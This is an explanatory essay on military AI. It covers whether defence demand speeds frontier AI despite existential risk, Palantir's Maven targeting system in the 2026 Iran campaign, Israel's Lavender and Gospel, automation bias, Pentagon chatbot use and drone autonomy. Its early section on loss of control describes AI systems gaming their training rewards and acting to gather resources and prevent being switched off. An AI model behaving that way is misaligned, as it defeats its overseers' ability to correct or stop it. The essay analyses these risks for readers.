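# Military uses of AI, and whether national-security demand drives AI development regardless of existential risk

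## What does it mean to say that military demand drives AI?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces or intelligence agencies use, for anything from office work to weapons. On 9 January 2026, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, issued a strategy for military AI. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior commanders and officials that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

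Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. A chatbot that flatters its user and a system that permanently escapes human control are both imperfectly aligned. Hegseth neither defined the phrase nor quantified either risk, so he could have been making a routine remark about unreliable software or accepting a risk to humanity's survival. His sentence does express what many people mean when they say that military demand drives AI. They mean that armed forces want the technology so much that it will be developed quickly, whether or not it is dangerous. That idea contains several claims, which need different evidence.

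### The technology and the danger

Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. In the United States, they come from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They are a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) argues that AI is more like the combustion engine or electricity, which make many other things possible, than like any particular weapon. Military demand drives nearly all progress in a weapon such as the nuclear warhead, because hardly anyone except states wants one. Engines had millions of civilian buyers, so an army could get better engines without having caused the improvement.

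Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all such work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived.

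Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The system need not be malicious or conscious. Developers train AI with rewards that stand in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn those rewards. Developers also remain largely unaware of why a trained system behaves as it does, so it may act differently in situations they never tested. A system with superhuman ability and almost any goal has reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off, since it can achieve nothing once it is off. Loss of control would be an existential catastrophe if it ended in human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Existential risk is the chance of such an outcome.

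People disagree about how big that chance is. In the same 2023 survey, forty per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too.

They also list two older dangers of an arms race: being overtaken by a rival and setting off a war. Defence ministries have long worried about both. A government can take these dangers very seriously without considering loss of control at all, so a reference to "the risks of AI" in a defence document is hard to interpret without knowing which risks the writer meant.

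### Three claims in one sentence

The causal claim is that defence demand makes AI advance faster than it otherwise would. This could happen in two ways. Defence money could pay for chips, researchers or products that companies would not have paid for themselves, or arguments about foreign rivals could stop governments from slowing the companies down. Counting defence contracts would reveal only the first effect, because the second requires no defence spending.

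Good evidence for the causal claim would be that a company moved up its schedule for a model, or that a government dropped a rule, because of military need. A comparison of periods or countries under more and less military pressure would be stronger evidence. Milner and Solstad attempt something like this for technology in general in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that competition among states makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed up the adoption of new technology, because leaders fear being vulnerable. This gives the causal claim only limited support, because adoption is different from invention and, as Milner and Solstad stress, most states rely on technology from abroad. An army could therefore adopt AI quickly without speeding up its development.

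Evidence that companies would have moved just as fast without the military weakens the claim that military demand drives AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, and commercial rivalry is an obvious explanation for sums that large. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, both constrained only by money and physics. The causal claim holds only if the superpowers' race is speeding up the companies' race. Hegseth describes the reverse, calling military AI a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation".

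The robustness claim adds that defence demand would have this effect whatever the danger. This is much stronger, and harder to test, because it concerns what governments would do if they believed in a danger they may not believe in now. Events in September 2026 illustrate the difficulty. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. President Trump played down the need, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), and policy did not change. But Trump also said that the critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", so his response does not show what he would do if he accepted the warning.

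A government that privately accepted a serious chance of losing control of AI and sped up development anyway would be evidence for robustness. Evidence against it would include a state giving up a weapon it wanted because the weapon endangered its owner, or changing course after an accident. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged major safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident. If such an incident could change policy, the demand for speed is not robust to everything.

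The normative claim is that it is right, or at least rational, for a state to let military competition set the pace of AI development. No number of military contracts could establish this, because it depends partly on values, such as how much worse extinction is than defeat, and partly on facts about the rival and the technology. Proof that a rival would continue regardless of what others did, and would use its lead to coerce them, would strengthen the claim. It would be weaker if the rival were likely to slow down when others did, or if the winner were likely to lose control of the AI it built.

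People hold these claims in different combinations. Rendall and colleagues think that the pressure to race is real and that yielding to it would be a grave mistake. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, want the United States to bring AI into its security agencies faster. They complain that those agencies buy slowly and lack early access to the latest models, which fits poorly with the claim that military demand sets the pace of AI development. The common mistake is to infer "we may as well do it" from "it will happen anyway". If the speaker's country is one of the two or three able to slow development, its own decision to go ahead is a large part of why development continues.

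### What "regardless" can mean

A government might press on because it thinks the danger is negligible. The clearest example is Trump, who had no concerns about AI extinction, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). Such a government acts on a belief that there is no danger, so strictly speaking it isn't disregarding one. A bad accident or a convincing demonstration might change that belief.

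Or it might think the danger is real but outweighed. US House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that AI needed "some guardrails" so that it "doesn't run away", but he also wanted the United States to keep its edge over China and would consider losing that edge a threat to national security. Hegseth's sentence has the same form, whatever he meant by alignment. Rendall and colleagues quote an extreme version from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials in a race might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind a rival. New evidence about AI's dangers may do little to persuade someone who thinks this way, unless it is strong enough to outweigh their concern about the rival. Evidence that the rival is less threatening could also change their mind.

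Another government might think the danger is real but see no use in stopping alone, because someone else would build the system and the danger would remain. The nearest example comes from companies. Garekar reports that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google support a coordinated slowdown, and the word "coordinated" suggests that they expect little from slowing down one at a time. The obvious remedy for anyone in this position is an agreement with a way to check that others keep it. Such an agreement has little appeal to a government that sees no danger.

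Politicians mix these attitudes. In the same conversation with reporters, Trump denied the danger, said that "whoever wins with AI wins", and argued that winning would help to deal with the risks. Even if the denial proved wrong, the other two reasons for the policy would remain, so convincing him of the danger might not be enough to change it.

### The security dilemma

The standard explanation in international relations for the sense of having one's hands tied is the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to be safe make another feel less safe and respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) attributes the difficulty of cooperation to the absence of any authority above states that could enforce a bargain between them. In one of its examples, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid Germany's coasts,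 block its trade and cut off its colonies, whatever Britain intended.

Jervis also reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would follow if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone built one, and if both did, and concluded that building was better on balance. He never considered the case in which neither built, and Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis. Hegseth similarly compares the United States moving fast with the United States moving slowly, and leaves out the possibility that both sides might go slower.

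The severity of the dilemma depends largely on how dangerous it would be to fall behind. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the country was secure enough to tolerate a Soviet lead, while supporters held that if the Soviets got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, so a false belief about a rival's programme can start an arms race as well as a true one. The dilemma is milder where defence is easier than attack, because a state can then make itself much safer while alarming its neighbours only a little. If defensive weapons also look different from offensive ones, it may not have to alarm them at all.

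AI does badly on that last point. From outside, a data centre that designs medicines looks much like one that plans cyberattacks, and AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out. It is less clear whether AI favours the attacker. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so remove its nuclear deterrent. Fearon thinks there are countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

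Jervis's examples fit superintelligence poorly in one respect. Britain was not at risk of losing control of the Royal Navy, but a state that builds a superintelligence first might lose control of it, so being first is not clearly better than being second. The dilemma can still operate if leaders ignore that risk, or if they think a rival's superintelligence would be even worse than a dangerous one of their own.

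### Two competitions under one name

Armed forces compete to field working AI systems in their units, command posts and weapons. Companies, and perhaps states, compete to build the most capable general model, and some of them aim for AGI or superintelligence. The phrase "the AI race" usually covers both competitions. Kahl and Mitre count five races between the United States and China. They separate the race to innovate, which they equate with the race for AGI, from the race to integrate AI into national security. They give the United States a narrow lead in the race for AGI and consider its position in the race to integrate AI far more precarious.

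A country could build the best models and still fall behind in using AI militarily. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that once models are good enough, the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems. A three-month lead in model quality could then disappear quickly. If this is right, an army could compete hard using models well behind the frontier, and its demand would do little to push the frontier forward. Hegseth evidently disagrees, at least about what his own forces need, because he wants the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release.

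The stakes of fielding military AI also differ from those of a race to superintelligence. Supporters of such a race expect superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that it would do so only if it produced an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability and undermined existing deterrents, particularly nuclear ones. If AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial machinery did, rivals could probably keep rough military parity. The fielding of military AI mostly resembles this gradual case. It also has no end point. Lawfare contributors criticize the race metaphor in general on these grounds, since AI has no equivalent of the space race's flag on the Moon.

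Evidence of military competition is often used to support claims about a race to build frontier models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) starts from Replicator, an American programme to build and deploy thousands of autonomous drones by 2025, and from Chinese and Russian targets for military automation by 2028–2030. It concludes that there is a general race in which only those willing to undermine safety can stay. Drone orders are good evidence that armies are competing to field weapons, but poor evidence that anyone is cutting corners on frontier models, which are different systems with different hazards. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys military systems from logistics software to swarms and concludes that criticisms of one type will not always apply to another. It recommends avoiding the word "AI" in these debates as far as possible.

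Policy makes the confusion worse. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, describes American strategy as deliberately merging defence modernisation, economic competitiveness and geopolitical influence. Officials who treat these as one project will naturally cite a threat to any one of them as a reason to speed up all three.

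The two competitions affect each other. A military that insists on the newest model is another customer for its developer, and a legislator who fears Chinese drones may vote against regulating American AI laboratories. But anyone who argues that military competition drives the laboratories' work has to show that link in budgets, contract terms, or governments' stated reasons for not regulating.

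## How do armed forces use AI to find targets and plan operations?

Most of the work in a long-range attack is done at desks. Analysts check images against other reports and write up a case for attacking a target. Other people then choose a weapon and authorize its use. A decision-support system is software that gathers data for this work and proposes targets, plans or priorities for a person to approve. It differs from an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

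The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 by applying image recognition to drone video. Google left the project after its employees protested in 2018. The Maven Smart System gained general-purpose language models only in late 2024. It now combines image recognition, which owes little to the race for AGI, with models from the companies in that race. Whether military demand could be speeding up the development of general-purpose models depends partly on how much the military gains from them.

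### One target, from sensor to strike

When an enemy missile launcher parks beside a warehouse, satellites, drones and radio intercepts may each pick up some trace of it. The Maven system puts those traces on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, drew on 179 data feeds. People decide where to send the drones and which feeds to connect. Much of Maven's value comes from bringing this data together. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that, without Maven, the army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes lack easy access to satellite images.

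A computer vision program then searches the images. Engineers train the program on pictures that people have labelled, at least four million in Maven's case, until it can pick out military objects in new pictures. On the screen, a yellow box marks the suspected launcher, and blue boxes mark friendly forces and places on the no-strike list. An analyst decides whether the yellow box really contains a launcher.

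The analyst's check matters a good deal. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are at least two years old, and they measure Maven and analysts separately, although in practice the two work together. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they once noticed the algorithm performing worse because the weather had changed, and that the developers quickly improved it.

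The software sometimes finds what people have missed. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) retells the story of Barakat, a Syrian farm labourer who was riding home in the vehicle. He lost an arm, and the two friends with him died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but this kind of image recognition could not identify who was inside.

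Matching the detection with other intelligence is supposed to answer such questions. For the launcher, that might mean comparing the new picture with last week's, or checking whether a military radio has been transmitting from the warehouse. Language models help most at this step. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who helped design its AI policy, told Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, that around 2019 a model could detect 20 people in a photo. A current model can also determine that none of them were there yesterday and that they are standing next to a vehicle with a certain range. It can "almost write the first draft of the intelligence report", which a human analyst then reviews.

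The launcher now joins a queue of other targets. The software sorts the queue by priorities the commander's staff have set. It also lists the aircraft or artillery within range, with their flying times and weapons, and can recommend one of them. An officer may accept the recommendation, reorder the queue or reject the target.

A commander then decides whether to strike, often with a military lawyer's advice. Under the laws of war, the target must be a military objective, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. At this point Maven only carries the request up the chain of command and the answer back down. But the commander probably knows about the warehouse, and about who works there at night, largely from what Maven has shown them.

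Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, once described selecting a target in a demonstration as "Left click, right click, left click." After the target is approved, the software sends its details to the firing unit, whose crew carries out the strike. In a 2023 exercise, a target's details went from Maven through an air operations centre to a B-52 bomber, which dropped live bombs on a training range. After a strike, analysts compare new images with the old ones, store their damage assessment in Maven and advise on whether to strike again.

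### Twenty people and two thousand

The army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Iraq cell, reputed to be the most efficient in American military history, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

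Her team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. Many interviewees had a stake in Maven's success. The two figures may also count different things, since the 20 sat in the targeting cell, whereas the 2,000 could include people who collected and processed intelligence elsewhere. The 20 also excludes engineers at the companies that helped develop Maven, of which there were at least 21.

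The comparison also measures efficiency, and an efficient cell can still choose bad targets. Scarlet Dragon ends with live fire at practice targets, so it could not show whether a smaller team would make more mistakes in a city. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) repeats the claim with less detail, saying that 20 soldiers in 2022 accomplished work that "had required 2,000 personnel" in 2003. The comparison is good evidence that Maven saves a great deal of staff time, but not that it does so by a factor of exactly 100.

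The targeting process has also become faster, from 743 minutes in the first exercise, in 2020, to reportedly less than one minute now. One senior targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That is a much smaller gain than one would expect from the headcount, perhaps because software speeds up preparing a decision far more than making it.

Maven has spread quickly. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for it. James Mazol, a senior official, told a conference that it had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). These totals may include people who seldom log in, since Central Command in 2024 had about 13,000 accounts but only about 2,500 regular users. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven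 has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. The Marine Corps widened its licensing on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported a Polish contract at the end of November. Ukraine has its own decision-support system, Delta, and China is experimenting with several.

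### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026 and struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. RTÉ reported that experts put this at roughly twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. By 11 March the count had reached 5,500, according to an update from the campaign's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, cited by CSET. Stanley later said that American forces had struck a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days with help from Maven.

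*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials have openly acknowledged relying on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The evidence about language models is weaker and comes mostly from anonymous sources. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report in which three people familiar with Maven described its role in real-time targeting. Anthropic's model Claude was embedded in Maven and remained there even though the Pentagon had just banned it in a dispute over terms of use, because no replacement was ready.

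The Post's sources said that Maven, "powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets", gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Some later accounts, including one in The Decoder, say Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but 1,000 was the number of targets American forces struck. Stanley has since credited a government version of xAI's model Grok, running through Maven, with helping to direct more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Language models were certainly used in the campaign, but it remains uncertain which model did what.

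It is also hard to say how much AI raised the pace. The number of targets struck depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available and how long planners have had to prepare. Strikes averaged about 340 targets a day over the 38 days, compared with 1,000 on the first day, as one would expect if much of the first day's list existed before the war. But the Post's sources said that Maven and Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude only that news stories and official statements "suggest" AI made the high tempo possible.

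Katrina Manson, who wrote the 2026 book *Project Maven*, has reported that image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to about 1,000, and that language models raised it again to 5,000. If that is right, language models multiplied capacity by five, which gives armed forces a real reason to want them. But Epic Fury averaged well below even the 1,000 targets a day that image recognition reportedly made possible. The extra capacity may still have been useful, since staff examine many targets that they never strike, but this campaign does not prove that the military needed it. The military also did not need one particular model. After the break with Anthropic, Palantir's technology chief said that Maven was using models from xAI and OpenAI, along with openly available ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

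The campaign's worst known mistake came on its first day, when a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children killed, while Klare's article puts the dead at over 170, most of them students. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door, and officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. People familiar with the case similarly told the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the target list probably contained an intelligence error.

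Reporting so far mostly blames people rather than AI for the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, which a reviewer would have noticed only by comparing current and old images. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, an analyst had recorded changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because the systems involved did not share data. CNN's sources said in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling staff to re-verify old intelligence. Officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

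Even if these accounts are accurate, the technology may be partly to blame, because a system that lets planners prepare far more strikes also makes each re-check seem like a bigger delay. But if CNN's sources are right, the software gave a correct warning and people overrode it, which is nearly the opposite of what critics of AI targeting usually fear.

### Gospel and Lavender

The critics' fear applies better to two Israeli systems, the Gospel and Lavender. Most of what the public knows about them comes from journalist Yuval Abraham's reports for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call in November 2023 and April 2024, which relied on anonymous intelligence officers. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while six of the officers said Lavender marks people as potential targets.

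Lavender used data from mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants. The army trained the system on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the system then scored other people from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled those members. A person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changed phones every few months or moved house often. Civilians displaced by a war also change phones and addresses, so those two features were liable to become less reliable as the fighting went on.

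In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, the officers said. After checking a random sample of several hundred by hand and finding the system about 90% accurate, the army authorised sweeping use of the list. If the same rate held for the entire list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The true figure could be higher or lower, because it depends on where the army set the cut-off score and what it counted as membership. The system could wrongly mark a police officer, or a militant's relative with a similar name.

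One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and called the human contribution a "stamp of approval". Because the militants were men, this check would catch women the system had marked by mistake, but it would miss nearly all wrongly marked men.

Less is public about the Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said the system produced 100 targets a day during an 11-day war in 2021, whereas the army had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. Abraham reported no comparable error rate for it.

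The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the legal definitions.

The disagreement is partly about words. A database that scores people by their likeness to militants does roughly what the officers described, whatever the military calls it. The larger disagreement is about practice, but the two accounts don't strictly contradict each other there, because an army can require an independent examination of each target while its officers complete one in 20 seconds. Settling the matter would require records of how long reviewers spent on each target and how many they rejected, and the military has not published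 any.

### When approval becomes a formality

The American position resembles the Israeli one. Cooper said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI could turn processes that used to take hours or days into seconds. According to Lee, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand complained at a hearing in April that she had not heard Hegseth promise that humans would make the final decisions. Even if sincere, such a promise does not specify what the human decision involves.

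Automation bias is the tendency to defer too readily to a machine. A person may overlook a problem because the machine failed to flag it, or follow its advice against better evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Participants with a computer aid did better than unaided ones as long as the aid worked. They did worse when it missed an event or gave a wrong instruction, even though they had reliable instruments showing what was happening.

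In March 2003, during the Iraq War, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. Patriot crews had very little time to question the system, and the British inquiry observed that they were trained to react quickly and to trust it.

The volume of decisions makes the problem worse because it leaves little time for each one. Army leaders hope that Maven will let a unit make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a team of 20 shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. The officer who could handle 80 targets an hour with Maven was spending 45 seconds on each, down from two minutes. That might be enough time for a warship at sea, but it is clearly too little for a building that used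 to be part of a military base.

Experts quoted by Tech Brew believe the pace of strikes in Iran has already reduced human oversight to a formality. The strike totals alone can't establish this, because staff may have reviewed many of the targets months earlier and the Pentagon has not disclosed how many people shared the work. The concern is reasonable, but so far it is based more on the pace of strikes and the Israeli officers' testimony than on any measurement of American reviewers.

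There is also evidence that people don't simply defer to machines. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an AI. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Overreliance appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that training could help, though members of the public answering a survey are under far less pressure than officers in a war who have other targets waiting.

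Defenders of decision-support systems add that human targeting was never very good. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, which large staffs and elaborate procedures failed to prevent. Software that reduces the time analysts spend searching gives them more time for checking, and Maven could in principle hold back any target whose intelligence is too old.

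A commander can use the time AI saves to pursue more targets, and the temptation to do so is strong in wartime. *Maven's dawn*, which examines the early use of AI in American operations in Somalia, found no evidence that the AI reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm rose there after Maven was introduced, but that does not by itself show that the AI caused the increase, especially since the number of strikes and the rules for approving them may also have changed.

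A low rejection rate might mean that the software's suggestions are excellent or that nobody is really checking them. Armed forces could find out which by mixing known mistakes into the queue during an exercise and counting how many the reviewers catch when working at different speeds.

### What most military users do with AI

Far more people use military AI for paperwork than for targeting, though targeting gets most of the attention. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial chatbots, to its roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model available. ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026, while the dispute over contract terms kept Claude out (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are all cleared for sensitive but unclassified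 material on the portal. The Pentagon wants ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and the suggested uses include filling out travel forms. Officials have also boasted of using the portal to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

The number of people who had used GenAI.mil passed 1.3 million by May and 1.5 million in June. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported the total at the start of July. On 22 September, Mazol also gave a total of 1.7 million and said that about half a million people used generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) cited another senior official for that higher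 figure. The total can't be lower than the number of users in one week, so Mazol was probably quoting an old total. Even half a million daily users is about five times the number of people who use Maven.

By April, staff had also used the portal to build 100,000 agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps. The number shows enthusiasm, but not how many of the agents work well or how many people still use them.

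Logistics lags behind targeting in its use of AI, though it should benefit from the same methods because it also involves combining many reports and matching needs with resources. Stanley said in September that the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply chains, and that it was working on being ready for fights of 90 to 180 days. Faster targeting makes this more urgent, since artillery that fires sooner also runs out of ammunition sooner. *Beyond Targeting* proposes decision-support systems for ammunition resupply and for planning air missions, which currently takes 72 hours. Neither system exists yet. The main obstacle, which a more capable model would do little to fix, is that individual units keep much of the necessary data in PowerPoint slides and homemade spreadsheets.

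Sensors and past repair records can help predict when an engine part will fail. The Pentagon has wanted to base maintenance on such predictions for two decades, but the US Government Accountability Office found in 2022 that the services had made limited progress. Translation is easier for language models, which can turn a captured document into rough English in seconds, leaving a linguist to check the important passages.

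Office work of this kind creates demand for AI companies' products, but mostly for the same ones that civilian offices buy. The Pentagon also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, but Stanley worries that there won't be enough computing power to run AI in everything. He has called for models that are "fit for purpose" in size and scope, to keep running costs down. Simple tasks such as handling travel forms are therefore unlikely to require the most capable model.

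## How much do drones and other weapons decide for themselves?

Maven proposes targets, and people order the attacks. Many drones now carry out part of an attack without help, and a few can reportedly pick their own targets. People call both kinds of drone "autonomous", which causes confusion because engineers can automate some of a weapon's tasks without automating the others.

### The jobs software can take over

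The pilot of a typical small attack drone in Ukraine watches video from its camera through goggles and steers it by radio. Software can take over part of this work, including navigation. Satellite signals have guided drones for decades, but armies jam those signals, so some drones compare the ground beneath them with stored images instead. Software can also recognise targets such as tanks in the camera picture, much as Maven does, but it runs on the drone. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that navigation aids and automatic target recognition are already routine in Ukraine.

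In terminal guidance, the operator marks a target on the screen, and software tracks it and steers towards it for the last stretch of the flight. The American Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it dives onto a target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that early versions could keep chasing a selected target after losing contact with the operator. A person still did most of the flying before the final dive.

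Coordinating many drones is less advanced. The American company Anduril advertises teams of drones "under the command of a single human operator". In Ukraine, there are usually more people than drones. CSIS counts three to six people for each small drone that hits a target, including the pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive, someone watching the sensors and a commander who approves the attack.

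The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar transmitters and dives onto them without anyone approving the individual target. It didn't need modern AI to do this, because a radar's signal is easy to recognise. Telling a soldier from a farmer in a camera image is far harder. A weapon's autonomy is therefore a poor guide to how advanced its AI is.

Drones can automate much of an attack while people still choose the targets. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, the drones could correct their course after losing the radio signal, use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. But operators had selected the final groups of targets on their screens.

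### Has anyone fielded a fully autonomous drone?

The strongest candidate for a weapon that chooses its own targets in the current war is the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia began using in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence considers it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. Ukraine has examined captured weapons closely, but as Russia's enemy it is not a neutral source. Even if the drone can attack on its own, its crew may not have used it that way in a given attack.

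*Defining Autonomy* is inconsistent about the V2U drone. It says Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems, but also says no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that takes a goal and works out everything else on board. Both statements can be true only if they use different standards for autonomy. For example, a drone that searches a field and attacks the first truck it recognises selects its own target, even if it cannot plan the mission.

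A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones hunting retreating forces and supply convoys in Libya without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out precision strikes.

Such disputes are hard to settle because the same drone can operate with more or less human control. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to complete a whole mission while an operator supervises and can step in, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each attack. An army could drop that requirement by changing its procedures, and an outside observer might not notice.

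### Why jamming rewards on-board guidance

A piloted drone depends on two radio links, one carrying video to the pilot and the other carrying commands back. A jammer drowns out either link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The connection is often weakest just before impact, because the drone is close to the jammer protecting the target and flying so low that hills or buildings can block the signal. A pilot may steer a drone for several kilometres and lose it in the last few hundred metres.

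With terminal guidance, the pilot needs the link only until they have marked the target. If the video feed then cuts out, the drone keeps flying toward the target by itself. A drone without terminal guidance is likely to crash or drift off course when it loses the link, so under heavy jamming even simple guidance software can be more valuable than a bigger warhead.

Both armies also avoid jamming by using drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jammers cannot interrupt a signal in a cable, so a person can keep full control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag, so it is an alternative to on-board guidance in some situations but not all.

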